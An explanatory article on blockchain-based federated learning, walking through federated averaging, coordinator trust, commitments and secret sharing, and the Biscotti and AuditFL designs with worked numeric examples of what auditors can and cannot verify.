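# Blockchain-based federated learning: auditable model updates and payment for honest participants

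## Federated learning, ledgers and the trust problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many parties without any of them handing the data over. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A coordinator, usually a server, collects the updates and combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type is excellent material for training a keyboard to suggest the next word, but much of it, including passwords, should stay on the phone. Hospitals and banks have since tried the same idea on records they cannot pool. *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*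 (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that federated learning across devices can involve up to ten billion of them, while federated learning across institutions generally involves fewer than a hundred.

Blockchain-based federated learning moves some or all of the coordinator's powers to a blockchain, an append-only ledger of which many machines keep identical copies. Its designers want a training history that outsiders can audit, some protection against malicious participants, and automatic payment for contributors.

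### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The coordinator picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the model's error on its own examples, often going through those examples several times, and returns the result. The coordinator then averages the results, giving each client a weight in proportion to the number of examples it trained on, and the average becomes the model for the next round. Write w for the current model, Δₖ for the update from client k, nₖ for the number of examples client k holds and n for the total across the chosen clients. Then

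new w = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

McMahan and colleagues call this federated averaging. They average whole models, whereas the formula averages updates, but the results are the same because every client starts from the same w.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently 2.00, and three clients.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
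| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The last column adds up to 0.04, so the new value is 2.04. A plain average of the three updates would have given about 2.17 because it ignores how much more data C has.

Clients do several passes over their data before reporting because communication is the bottleneck on phones. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, this extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging also depends on a common starting point. When they trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points and averaged the parameters, the averaged model performed badly, but when the two models shared a starting point, the average did better than either model alone. It therefore matters which version of the model each client received, and a ledger can record this.

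### What each side takes on trust

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients must still place some trust in the server. If the coordinator in the example leaves out C, the new value becomes 2.25, and A and B can't notice because they see only the finished model. Balla and Lalis (2026) write in *AuditFL* that a compromised or biased coordinator can censor clients, hide updates, manipulate the sum, and publish a result whose inputs nobody else can reconstruct. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, add that it can re-weight updates or swap them for others. Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, consider a coordinator that tampers with the weights to weaken the model's privacy. The coordinator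 often controls any payments too, and Cai and colleagues report that clients fear losing their reward because someone miscounts their work. Training also stops if the server breaks down.

Federated learning hides the clients' data from the coordinator by design, so the coordinator cannot check what they did with it. If A claims 1,100 examples when it has 100, the new value becomes 2.22, and if pay is proportional to data volume, A collects eleven times what it is owed. A client may also free-ride by sending made-up numbers and taking the model or the money without training.

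In poisoning, the more aggressive version, the client either corrupts its own training data, for instance by relabelling one class of images as another, and then trains normally, or skips the training and crafts a harmful update directly. It may want to degrade the model in general or to plant a backdoor, an error that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite attacks that optimise the poisoned update to get past such rules.

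Model updates can leak training data, although Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning*, wrote that nobody can derive the raw data from an update. McMahan and colleagues had given a counterexample in a footnote two years earlier. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient (the direction in which training pushes each parameter) reveal exactly which words the user typed. Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018), in *Biscotti*, reconstructed a recognisable handwritten zero and a blurred female face from gradients. They worked from sums over many examples, so the pictures show what a class looks like on average and not any one person, but a single client's update gives an attacker more to work with.

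The coordinator is best placed to attack the privacy of individual clients. Removing it does not end the danger and can increase it. Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* that when peers exchange parameters directly, every participant can attack the others' privacy. Shayan and colleagues saw that the defences against poisoning and privacy attacks conflict, because anyone can search published updates for private data as well as poison, while hiding the updates also conceals the poisoned ones.

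### How a ledger works

A blockchain stores its entries in blocks, and each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any length, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If someone changes an old entry, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block. To hide the change, they would have to rebuild every later block and then get the other machines to replace their copies.

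What stops this is consensus, the procedure by which the machines agree on the next block. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin introduced, they race to solve a puzzle: keep changing a number in the block until its hash falls below a target. The winner's block joins the chain, the others adopt the longest chain they see, and rewriting history means redoing all that work faster than everybody else. Under proof of stake, which Ethereum now uses, a weighted lottery picks the next writer. Balla and Lalis give the chance of being picked in a given time slot as roughly

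τ × (own stake / total stake)

where τ sets how often the lottery produces a writer, and stake is what a participant holds in the system and may forfeit for misconduct. The number of identities does not appear in the formula. That is the protection against a Sybil attack, in which one person registers a thousand false accounts to gain influence: a stake in a thousand pieces wins as often as the same stake in one.

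Both methods suit permissionless ledgers, which anyone may join. On a permissioned ledger, only approved members take part, and they usually agree by committee vote. Somebody has to decide whom to admit. Cai and colleagues note that voting generally handles more transactions than puzzles or lotteries do, but copes badly with very large networks because it takes a lot of messages. In every case, the guarantee depends on an assumption about the majority of computing power, stake or votes. Shayan and colleagues, for example, assume that honest peers hold more than 70% of the stake.

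A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. All the ledger's machines run it and check one another's results. In federated learning, a contract might take a deposit from each client, accept entries until a deadline and then pay out by a fixed rule. Ethereum-type ledgers measure this work in gas. The sender of a transaction pays for its gas at a price that varies by network, so Balla and Lalis report gas rather than money.

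Every machine running a ledger repeats the computation and stores the data, so keeping a model with millions of parameters on one takes a lot of computation and storage. Balla and Lalis therefore leave training, summing and the model files off chain, and put only fingerprints and payments on chain. Anyone who downloads a file can hash it and check that the result matches the recorded fingerprint. A fingerprint can't recover a missing file, so their design has to assume that the off-chain storage doesn't lose files.

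### Hiding the updates and still checking them

A commitment is a short value that fixes a hidden number. It keeps the number secret, and it prevents whoever made it from later pretending that the number was something else. Lesaignoux and colleagues use the Pedersen commitment, which for a message m is

c = m·G + o·H

where G and H are public elements of a mathematical group and o is a random number that the client picks. In their protocol the client sends o to the coordinator together with the update, and outsiders see neither. These commitments add up. The sum of the commitments to two messages is a commitment to the sum of the messages, with the two random numbers added together as well.

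This lets an outsider check a total without seeing its parts. Multiplying the last column of the table by 100 gives the whole numbers 4, 6 and −6. Each client publishes a commitment to its number. The coordinator announces the total, 4, along with the sum of the three random numbers, and anyone can add the three commitments and see whether they match. If the coordinator left out C, its total would be 10 and the check would fail. The check would fail only because everyone can see C's commitment, and a ledger is useful for making it public.

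Zero-knowledge proofs can handle statements more complicated than a sum. A prover convinces others that hidden values satisfy a stated relation without revealing anything else about them. Robust aggregation is awkward to prove this way because many of its rules sort or compare updates, and the proof must not reveal the result of any comparison. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore designed a simpler rule around operations that take little computation to prove.

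Commitments hide the updates from outsiders, and secure aggregation also hides them from the coordinator, which learns only the sum. In one simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C have updates of 4, 6 and −6, and A and B share 17, A and C share 9, and B and C share 5. A sends 4 + 17 + 9 = 30, B sends 6 − 17 + 5 = −6, and C sends −6 − 9 − 5 = −20. The total is still 4. The coordinator also cannot tell whether any of those numbers hides an absurd update, so privacy again conflicts with policing.

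Nor does a secret sum protect against what the sum itself gives away, as the reconstructed face shows. Differential privacy deals with that by adding random noise. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With a small ε, the output looks much the same whether or not a given person took part. A smaller ε also requires more noise, which increased errors in Shayan and colleagues' digit-recognition tests.

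### Three questions to keep apart

People often describe a blockchain-based system as "trustworthy" or "verifiable" without saying what it is that anyone can verify. Three separate things could be meant:

1. Is the record intact?
2. Did the parties carry out the computation as stated?
3. Was the contribution honest and useful?

Suppose that client A makes up an update of +40 instead of doing the training it claims to have done. It signs the update, stores the file and puts the fingerprint on the ledger. Every machine agrees on the entry. The coordinator applies the averaging formula correctly, and the model's parameter goes from 2.00 to 6.00. The record is intact, but A's contribution was neither honest nor useful.

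Now suppose A is more careful and gives its 100 examples false labels, then trains on them exactly as the rules require. Even a cryptographic proof that A ran the training program correctly would pass, because A did run it correctly. So a yes to the second question does not answer the third either.

In Balla and Lalis's system, the machines that keep the ledger check identifiers, deadlines and payments but never open a model file. An auditor who can fetch the files can redo the sum and expose a false result. Poisoned updates can still get in, and the system relies on the task's aggregation rule to deal with them.

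### Two designs from 2018, and what came after

The first of these systems appeared within a few months of each other. Kim and colleagues, at Yonsei University in Seoul and the University of Oulu in Finland, posted BlockFL in August 2018. They objected that in ordinary federated learning a single faulty server distorts everyone's model and nobody pays the devices. In BlockFL, each device sends its update to a miner, one of the machines that run the ledger. The miners exchange and check the updates, then compete at proof of work, and the winner publishes a block containing all the updates. Every device downloads the block and computes the average itself, so the devices no longer have to accept a coordinator's sum. This lets everyone read everyone else's updates, which Kim and colleagues did not see as a problem because they thought updates revealed nothing about the underlying data.

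BlockFL pays each device according to the number of examples it claims. Because devices might inflate this number, Kim and colleagues had miners compare it with the device's reported computing time, relying on protected hardware from Intel to keep that report truthful. Without the hardware, a device could pass the check by inflating both figures consistently. Most of their analysis concerns delay. If blocks come too fast, two miners often publish at nearly the same moment and the round has to restart, and if they come too slowly, everyone waits. They derived the best block rate and evaluated it numerically, by default with ten devices and ten miners.

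Shayan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia followed with Biscotti in November 2018. It treats poisoning and leakage as the main problems and removes the separate miners. Peers train the model and take turns checking one another. A lottery weighted by stake assigns the roles, and peers earn stake by contributing.

Surveys differ on how much research has followed. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning*, describe the growth in publications as exponential; their search found 756 papers, of which they kept 135. For medical uses alone, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Federated Learning With Blockchain in the Medical Field*, found 2,547 results for January 2018 to February 2025. Their search terms were broad and nearly half the results were duplicates, and they kept 111 after screening.

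Gabrielli and colleagues, whose survey now runs to early 2026, found that work on blockchain designs surged and then declined. Of the 35 papers they selected, 12 use a blockchain, nearly all of them from 2019 to 2022, while work on peer-to-peer designs without a ledger continued. Ten of the 12 tested their systems on MNIST, a standard and fairly easy collection of handwritten digits. Gabrielli and colleagues suspect that once researchers understood the overheads, they stopped using a blockchain by default and kept it for jobs like auditing and payment. The survey probably exaggerates the drop, since it included only systems that hand the aggregation to peers. AuditFL, from October 2026, would not have qualified because it keeps its coordinator and uses the ledger to hold it to account.

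## One training round in Biscotti

Each training round, Biscotti adds one block containing the updated model to its ledger. It publishes only the sum of the updates, whereas Kim and colleagues put every update on the ledger in readable form. It is also designed to hide each update even from the peers who inspect it and add it up. Peers called noisers supply random numbers that hide the updates, verifiers reject suspicious updates, and aggregators add up the rest. The stake-weighted lottery reassigns these jobs every round.

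Shayan and colleagues posted the protocol in 2018 and published a revised version in a journal in 2021. The journal version keeps the same steps but calls the consensus method "proof-of-federation" and changes some assumptions. The default setup has 100 peers. In each round, 3 of them verify, 3 aggregate and the other 94 train. Each trainer gets noise from 2 noisers, each verifier looks at 70 updates, and 35 updates end up in the block.

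### The genesis block

Training starts from the first block, called the genesis block, which a trusted authority gives to all peers through some channel outside the system. It contains:

- the starting model, the training settings and the number of rounds, T
- a public key for making commitments
- every peer's own public key, for checking signatures and lottery results
- commitments by every peer to the noise it will supply in each of the T rounds
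- the starting stakes and the rule for changing them

The authority never sees an update and has nothing to do once training begins, but a lot depends on the genesis block it supplies. The starting stakes determine who is likely to win the first lotteries, and Shayan and colleagues suggest only loosely that these could come from a data marketplace, a reputation score shared by several agencies, or a social network. They also describe Biscotti as a public system that peers can join or leave at any time. But a newcomer missing from the genesis block has no key or committed noise there, and neither version of the paper explains how to add them.

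The commitment key comes from a scheme that Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (2010). It turns an update of any length into a single short value. The peer treats the numbers in its update as the coefficients of a polynomial φ(x) = φ₀ + φ₁x + φ₂x² + … and computes

COMM(φ) = g^φ(α) = g^φ₀ · (g^α)^φ₁ · (g^α²)^φ₂ · …

Here g is a public element of a mathematical group and α is a secret number. The key lists g, g^α, g^(α²) and so on, which is enough to compute the commitment without knowing α.

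Nobody should know α, because anyone who did could commit to one update and later produce a different one. For example, suppose all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, with g = 2 and α = 3, so that the key is the pair 2 and 8. The update (4, 1) gets the commitment 2⁴ · 8¹ = 128, which leaves remainder 13. Someone who knows α can calculate 4 + 1·3 = 7 and find that the update (7, 0) has the same commitment, since 2⁷ is also 128. In a real group the numbers are so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out α from the key.

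Kate and colleagues leave the setup to a trusted or distributed authority. According to *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* (2020), an online explainer, several parties should generate the key together, using a protocol that discards α. Biscotti's genesis block includes the key, but Shayan and colleagues don't specify who generates it. They also call the commitments "unconditionally binding", which is too strong. Kate and colleagues prove only that changing a committed value is as hard as a mathematical problem that they assume nobody can solve.

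### Drawing the roles

At the start of a round, Biscotti uses the hash of the latest block to choose committees of verifiers and aggregators. The total stake forms a ring, on which each peer owns a stretch as long as its stake. With 100 peers at the default 10 units each, the ring has 1,000 positions, and peer 44 owns positions 430 to 439. If the hash maps to position 437, peer 44 gets the first seat. Hashing the hash again gives the next position, and so on until the committees are full. Every peer holds the latest block, so each can repeat the calculation and get the same committees. A peer cannot be a verifier and an aggregator in the same round, and committee members do not submit updates.

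The lottery is weighted by stake, so false identities win no extra seats. Attackers also cannot plan for a particular round far ahead, because the hash depends on a block that does not exist yet. However, whoever assembles a block sees its hash first, and Shayan and colleagues don't discuss whether an aggregator could try several valid versions of the block and publish the one that gives its allies seats. *DICE* (2026), which also picks committees by stake, makes newly registered validators wait before they count, so that nobody can influence an election by timing their registration.

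Noisers are drawn differently, because if everyone could work out who would supply a given peer's noise, an attacker would know when peers it controlled were about to be chosen. Each peer therefore starts its draw from a private number, which it gets from a verifiable random function. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues define this in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (2023) as a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The peer runs the function on the hash of the latest block, using its secret key, and gets a number and a proof. It then walks round the same ring from that number to find its noisers. The peer can't keep redrawing until it gets noisers it prefers, because each key and block give only one valid number.

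### Training and masking

Each of the remaining peers uses a small batch of its own examples to compute an update Δw to the current model. Each round consists of one such step. In the method of McMahan and colleagues, clients make several passes over their data before reporting, so Biscotti's peers have to communicate much more for the same amount of training. Biscotti also adds up the updates without weighting them by the number of examples used, so a peer gains nothing by exaggerating how much data it has.

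The verifiers must judge the update, but an update can reveal the data behind it. The peer therefore asks its noisers for the noise vectors they committed to for this round, written ζ, and sends the verifiers only

masked update = Δw + Σₖ ζₖ

Each noiser generates normally distributed noise by drawing one random vector per example in a batch, with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε in each coordinate, then adding the vectors and scaling the sum like an update. The parameter δ slightly loosens the definition of differential privacy by allowing the ε guarantee to fail with a very small probability. At the default ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation is about 2.4 before scaling, while the training rule limits the length of a gradient to 1.

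Biscotti leaves the noise out of the final sum, so the model is as accurate as it would have been without masking. This would allow an attack if peers could choose their own noise. Suppose a poisoner wants to push a parameter by +40 where honest peers push it by about +4. It would choose noise of −36, so the verifiers would see a harmless +4, but the model would get +40 once the noise was removed.

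Two rules stop peers from choosing noise that would disguise a poisoned update. First, all peers commit to their noise for every round before training starts, when nobody can calculate which noise would work because nobody knows what the model will look like in later rounds. Second, each peer has to use other peers' noise. With 100 peers and 100 rounds, the genesis block holds 10,000 noise commitments.

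Using other people's noise makes collusion possible. A noiser, Alice, could tell a verifier, Bob, what noise she committed to, and he could subtract it to see the update of their victim, Carol. Alice could also commit to noise of all zeros, but this would be easy to spot because the commitment would be g⁰ = 1. To guard against collusion, each peer gets several noisers and draws them with its secret key. Shayan and colleagues estimate that attackers need to control all of Carol's noisers plus at least one verifier. With the default of two noisers, someone with 30% of the stake would supply both about 9% of the time.

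The true risk looks higher than that. The table of committed noise has one vector per peer and round, so two contributors who draw the same noiser in the same round get the same vector. A dishonest contributor could give that vector to Bob even if the noiser is honest. The paper's analysis omits this possibility.

### The verifiers' vote

Each verifier receives the masked update, a commitment to the unmasked update, the commitments to the noise, and the proof that the noisers are the right ones. It then checks that

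COMM(Δw + Σₖ ζₖ) = COMM(Δw) · Πₖ COMM(ζₖ)

The verifier computes the left side from the masked update and the right side from commitments alone. The commitments to the noise are already in the genesis block. The equation works because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents. In the toy group, an update of (4, 1) has commitment 13 and noise of (2, 1) has commitment 9. The masked update is their sum, (6, 2), which has commitment 2, and 13 · 9 = 117 also leaves remainder 2.

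If the peer had committed to (5, 1) but shown the verifier (6, 2), the product would have been 3 · 9 = 27, which leaves remainder 4, and the verifier would have rejected the update. The verifier can therefore confirm, without knowing the update or the noise, that the masked numbers are the committed update plus the committed noise. Only the verifiers can do this check, because masked updates never go on the ledger.

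The verifiers then filter out poisoned updates with Multi-Krum, which scores each masked update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and rejects those furthest from the rest. Each verifier keeps 37 of 70 updates and signs their commitments. An update goes forward if a majority of verifiers sign it, which is two of the three in the default committee. One corrupt verifier therefore can't get its colluders' updates approved alone, but two can. Verifiers may also receive different sets of 70 updates and so approve different ones. Sometimes fewer than the 35 updates needed for a block get a majority, and the aggregators wait until a time limit expires.

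The noise also interferes with the filter. *Fantastyc* (2024), a later blockchain design for larger models, criticizes Biscotti on this point. It argues that without the noise, a single compromised verifier could expose the raw updates, so operators have to find an amount that protects the updates but still lets the filter work.

### Adding up hidden updates

The aggregators have to add up the unmasked updates, but if a contributor sent them its update directly, masking would no longer keep it private. The contributor therefore splits the update into secret shares, using a method by Adi Shamir that relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

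For example, three contributors might have the updates (4, 1), (6, 2) and (−6, 1). Written as polynomials, these are 4 + x, 6 + 2x and −6 + x. Each contributor evaluates its polynomial at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and sends one value to each of four aggregators.

| Aggregator | A: 4 + x | B: 6 + 2x | C: −6 + x | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 5 | 8 | −5 | 8 |
| x = 2 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 12 |
| x = 3 | 7 | 12 | −3 | 16 |
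| x = 4 | 8 | 14 | −2 | 20 |

Each aggregator adds up its own row and announces only the sum. Any two sums determine the line 4 + 4x, so the total update is (4, 4), and nobody has seen A's, B's or C's line.

A real update of length d becomes a polynomial of degree d. The contributor makes 2(d + 1) shares and divides them equally among the aggregators. Because d + 1 shares are enough to rebuild the polynomial, half of the aggregators can recover any contributor's update by pooling their shares. When the committee has an even number of members, privacy therefore requires at least one more honest aggregator than the half that Shayan and colleagues say is enough. In the table, two dishonest aggregators out of four could rebuild A's line.

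Even one share reveals a little about A's update. The aggregator at x = 1 learns that A's two numbers add up to 5. In Biscotti all the coefficients belong to the update, so every share narrows down what the update can be. In Shamir's original method the secret is one number and the other coefficients are random, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

A contributor might try to cheat by getting a harmless update past the verifiers and then sending out shares of a poisoned one. To prevent this, the contributor must send each share with a witness, a short proof that the share belongs to the polynomial in the signed commitment. The witness, devised by Kate and colleagues, relies on the fact that φ(x) − 6 divides exactly by x − 2 only if φ(2) is 6. For A's line, 4 + x − 6 is x − 2, so the quotient is 1. If A claimed that φ(2) was 7, it would have to divide x − 3 by x − 2, which leaves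 a remainder. The witness is a commitment to the quotient, and the aggregator can check it without learning the polynomial. Each aggregator also checks that a majority of the verifiers signed the commitment.

### The new block

Once an aggregator has verified sums from half of the committee, including its own, it can compute the total update and build the next block. The block contains the hash of the previous block, the total update, the full new model, a commitment to each update in the total, the verifiers' signatures on those commitments, and the new stakes. The aggregator sends the block to the peers it knows, and they pass it on.

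Anyone who receives the block can check the total against

COMM(Σᵢ Δwᵢ) = Πᵢ COMM(Δwᵢ)

In the toy group the three commitments are as follows.

| Contributor | Update | Commitment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 2⁴ · 8¹ | 13 |
| B | (6, 2) | 2⁶ · 8² | 2 |
| C | (−6, 1) | 2⁻⁶ · 8¹ | 3 |

Their product is 13 · 2 · 3 = 78, which leaves remainder 9. The announced total is (4, 4), and 2⁴ · 8⁴ = 65,536 also leaves 9. If an aggregator dropped C and announced (10, 3), the commitment to that total would be 2¹⁰ · 8³ = 524,288, which leaves 3, and the mismatch would reveal the omission. An outsider can confirm that the total consists of exactly the listed updates without seeing any of them.

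An outsider can rerun the lottery from the previous block's hash, check that the signatures come from the verifiers the lottery picked, and check that adding the summed updates to the old model gives the new one. Peers reject a block that fails these checks and hold no separate vote on it. Because they all compute the same committees, rival blocks should be rare. Peers drop updates that arrive too late, and if a committee member crashes, they move on to the next round after a time limit.

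A later reader can count the verifiers' signatures but can't rerun Multi-Krum, because the block doesn't contain what the verifiers saw. The reader therefore has to trust that the committee ran the filter properly. Nothing in the block shows that an update came from training on real data, either. Biscotti does provide an elegant way to check that the sum was computed correctly, but the only evidence that a contribution was honest and useful is that most of a small committee signed it.

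### Stake as influence and pay

After each round, Biscotti by default gives 5 units of stake to each verifier, each aggregator and each peer whose update went into the total. Noisers get nothing for supplying noise.

The network starts with 1,000 units of stake, and with the default committees, 35 contributors and 6 committee members share 205 new units per round. A peer that earns in the first round then has 15 of 1,205 units, or 1.2% of the lottery, while a peer that misses out has 0.8%. After five such rounds, earned stake exceeds the stake in the genesis block. Peers whose updates keep passing the filter therefore soon become the most likely to be chosen to filter later updates.

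Biscotti also uses stake as the reward. Shayan and colleagues assume that stake entitles its holder to money at the end of training, but they don't build the payout. In the journal version, they compare Biscotti with seven other systems and mark it as lacking payment by smart contract, which two of the others, FedCoin and DeepChain, have.

Every accepted update earns the same 5 units of stake, and an update is accepted if it resembles the others. This rule is cruder than *Biscotti*'s description of stake as proportional to a peer's contribution to the model, or the journal version's reference to "beneficial" updates. A lazy peer could take last round's total from the ledger, divide it by 35 and submit the result as its own update. It would look like a typical honest update and would probably pass. Neither version of the paper discusses this. *PoCQ* (2026), a more recent design, lists slightly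 altered copies among its unsolved problems and proposes tying each update to the work that produced it.

### What has to hold

Biscotti's defences rest on several assumptions, most of which Shayan and colleagues state explicitly. They assume that a trusted party distributes a correct genesis block, that honest participants hold more than 70% of the stake throughout training, and that everyone can look up everyone else's stake. Newer designs make similar assumptions, and *DICE* still needs more than two thirds of the stake to be honest.

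In the 2018 version, the attacker could control at most 30% of the peers, and in the journal version at most 30% of the stake. The stake limit suits Biscotti's stake-weighted lottery better, because an attacker can easily create many identities. But Multi-Krum counts each peer's update equally, regardless of stake. An attacker who spread 10% of the stake over 200 identities would win a majority of the three verifier seats in only about 3% of rounds, yet could supply most of the 70 updates that a verifier checks. The main obstacle to this attack is the genesis block, because whoever compiles it decides which keys to include. In practice, that makes Biscotti closer to a permissioned system than its description suggests.

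Multi-Krum also becomes unreliable unless peers draw their training examples evenly and independently. Shayan and colleagues give the example of a peer that is the only one with pictures of the digit 1. Its honest update would point in an unusual direction, and Multi-Krum could throw it out. They didn't run into this problem because they had divided their data uniformly among the peers. Hospitals with different kinds of patients could not assume that their data is distributed this way.

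Shayan and colleagues defend against label flipping, in which an attacker mislabels one class of examples. They exclude backdoors, mathematically optimised poison, and any attack that takes the filter into account. The last exclusion is significant because the filter is public. Gabrielli and colleagues likewise conclude that Biscotti can become less robust if attackers adapt to its filter or gain control of committee selection. In the journal version, Shayan and colleagues note that operators could replace Multi-Krum with another rule that works on updates alone, such as the median. Their own earlier prototype used a different filter.

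### Limits that its designers admit

Multi-Krum needs many honest updates in every round. When peers keep dropping out, there may be too few, and attackers can race to submit their own updates first.

Biscotti can only train small models. Shayan and colleagues tested models with 25 and 7,850 parameters in 2018, and in the journal version they reached 117,540 before the system failed. They attribute the limit to communication between peers and leave models with millions of parameters to future work. *Fantastyc* attributes it to the ledger, because Biscotti stores the whole model on chain. Biscotti's public code, last released in December 2020, requires Python 2.7.12.

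The total on the ledger contains no noise, so it can still leak what a whole class of examples has in common, as the reconstructed face showed. Shayan and colleagues accepted this risk to preserve accuracy and promise to protect only single examples. That gives little protection to someone whose data make up a whole class, as in face recognition.

The hardest limit to fix is that a peer could act honestly for a while, build up stake and then attack. Shayan and colleagues concede this, though they expect large stakeholders to behave because they earn more by taking part and have money to collect at the end. Peers that poison from the beginning lose influence as honest ones accumulate stake, but a patient attacker keeps its share because it behaves honestly at first.

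Biscotti's rewards may increase an attacker's share of the stake. Suppose one attacker with fast machines controls 30 of the 100 peers, and they submit good updates quickly enough to fill 30 of the 35 places in each block. They earn 150 of the 205 new units per round. After five rounds they hold 1,050 of 2,025 units, more than half of the stake, without breaking any rules. In 2018 Shayan and colleagues left a more robust stake rule to future work, and the journal version describes the same problem without solving it.

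## What an auditor can check in different designs

Someone who reads a Biscotti block can confirm that the updates were summed correctly, but has to trust that the verifiers filtered them correctly. Other designs let an outsider check more than this or less, depending on what goes on the ledger and who combines the updates. Some systems put every update on the ledger. At least one has no ledger and relies on evidence from the processors that did the work.

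### Updates and averaging on the ledger

Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *ZK-HybridFL*, describe Blade-FL as one of the systems they want to improve on. Each node signs its update and broadcasts it as a transaction. The other nodes test the updates on a public dataset, discard those with too high an error, and average the rest. They then compete at proof of work, and the winner's block records the accepted updates and the new model on the ledger.

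Anyone with a copy of this ledger can rerun the test and recompute the average years later, and there are no separate files to lose. But everyone can also read everyone else's updates, as in BlockFL. Taherpour and Wang point out that nodes will adapt their models to the public dataset, and that changes in their scores from round to round can reveal something about their private data.

A smart contract can also add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey 13 systems with verifiable steps, including Federify. Federify's clients encrypt their updates, and several key holders have to cooperate to decrypt the total. The sum needs no separate proof because the contract itself computes it. Federify trains only a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model far smaller than a typical neural network.

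### AuditFL's thin ledger

Balla and Lalis put as little as possible on the ledger. In AuditFL, the coordinator first uploads the starting model to off-chain storage and registers the task. The entry contains the model's hash, which serves as its identifier, and rules that nobody can change later: the deadlines, the deposit size, and the method for scoring and combining updates. The coordinator then pays into a reward pool.

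A client joins a round by locking a deposit in exchange for a ticket. Each ticket allows one update in that round, and an account can hold only a limited number of tickets. The client trains, uploads its update to off-chain storage and records the update's identifier against its ticket. The contract rejects an identifier submitted without a ticket, or a second identifier for the same ticket.

After the deadline, the coordinator reads the tickets from blocks old enough that the ledger's machines are unlikely to replace them. It sorts the tickets and tries a limited number of times to fetch each file. Clients whose files arrive in the right format get their deposits back. Updates that also score above zero go into the new model. The coordinator uploads that model and finalises the round with one transaction listing the model's identifier, the included tickets, the refunds and the scores. The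 contract checks that the tickets are valid for this round and that the lists match, then credits the clients, who claim their refunds and their rewards, which rise with the score.

A client loses its deposit if it reserves a ticket and publishes nothing, or if its file is missing or malformed. A client that publishes a useless update in the right format pays only the transaction fees. The deposits therefore do more to discourage clients from reserving tickets they don't use than to discourage poisoning.

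### Replaying a round

An auditor starts from the round's registered rules, the previous model and the list of tickets. They fetch each included update, check its hash and format, recompute its score if the test data are public, and rerun the aggregation rule. If the hash of the result matches the identifier on the ledger, the coordinator combined those updates correctly. The auditor can also recalculate the refunds and rewards.

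The match has to be exact, and computers round decimals as they add. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. That difference produces a completely different hash, so everyone needs to add the updates in the same order, which the sorted tickets provide. Training is much harder to repeat. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) note in *ExclaveFL* that a second training run can produce a different model even with the same code and data, and an auditor of federated learning doesn't have the data.

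Suppose the coordinator from the earlier example wants to leave out client C, which would change the new value from 2.04 to 2.25. If it publishes 2.25 but lists all three clients as included, the replay gives 2.04 and the auditor can detect the lie. If it lists only A and B, the replay matches the published value, and the auditor has to find out why C is missing. The coordinator can't claim that C never submitted anything, because C's identifier is on the ledger, but it can claim that C's update scored zero. An auditor can refute this only if the test data are public.

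The coordinator could also claim that it couldn't fetch C's file. The contract never fetches files, so it would accept the claim, and C would lose its deposit and its place in the round. An auditor who finds the file a week later can't tell whether it was available at the deadline.

Balla and Lalis claim that their design, AuditFL, makes deviations detectable and the coordinator accountable, which they acknowledge is weaker than a cryptographic proof of correct aggregation. None of AuditFL's six types of transaction lets anyone contest a finalised round. If an auditor discovers a false model, the evidence is public, but the payments stand and the next round starts from the false model. Only clients put down deposits, and the main penalty for the coordinator is that clients may avoid it in future.

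*RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) compares a ledger with a simpler log in which the server chains together hashes of the updates. The log could hold the same evidence, but a dishonest server could rewrite all of it. The ledger prevents this and requires clients to sign their updates, so they can't later deny submitting them.

### Proving the aggregation

An auditor can check a proof of correct computation instead of repeating the work. In *zkFL* (2023), the coordinator combines the updates off chain and proves that it did so correctly, and the ledger's machines check the proof without seeing any client's model. Each client can also look for its own encrypted update among the proof's public inputs. *zkFL-Health* (2025), a similar design for medical data, finalises a round only after a smart contract accepts the proof, so a coordinator that drops C from the sum can't finish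 the round. AuditFL would accept the false result and rely on someone noticing it.

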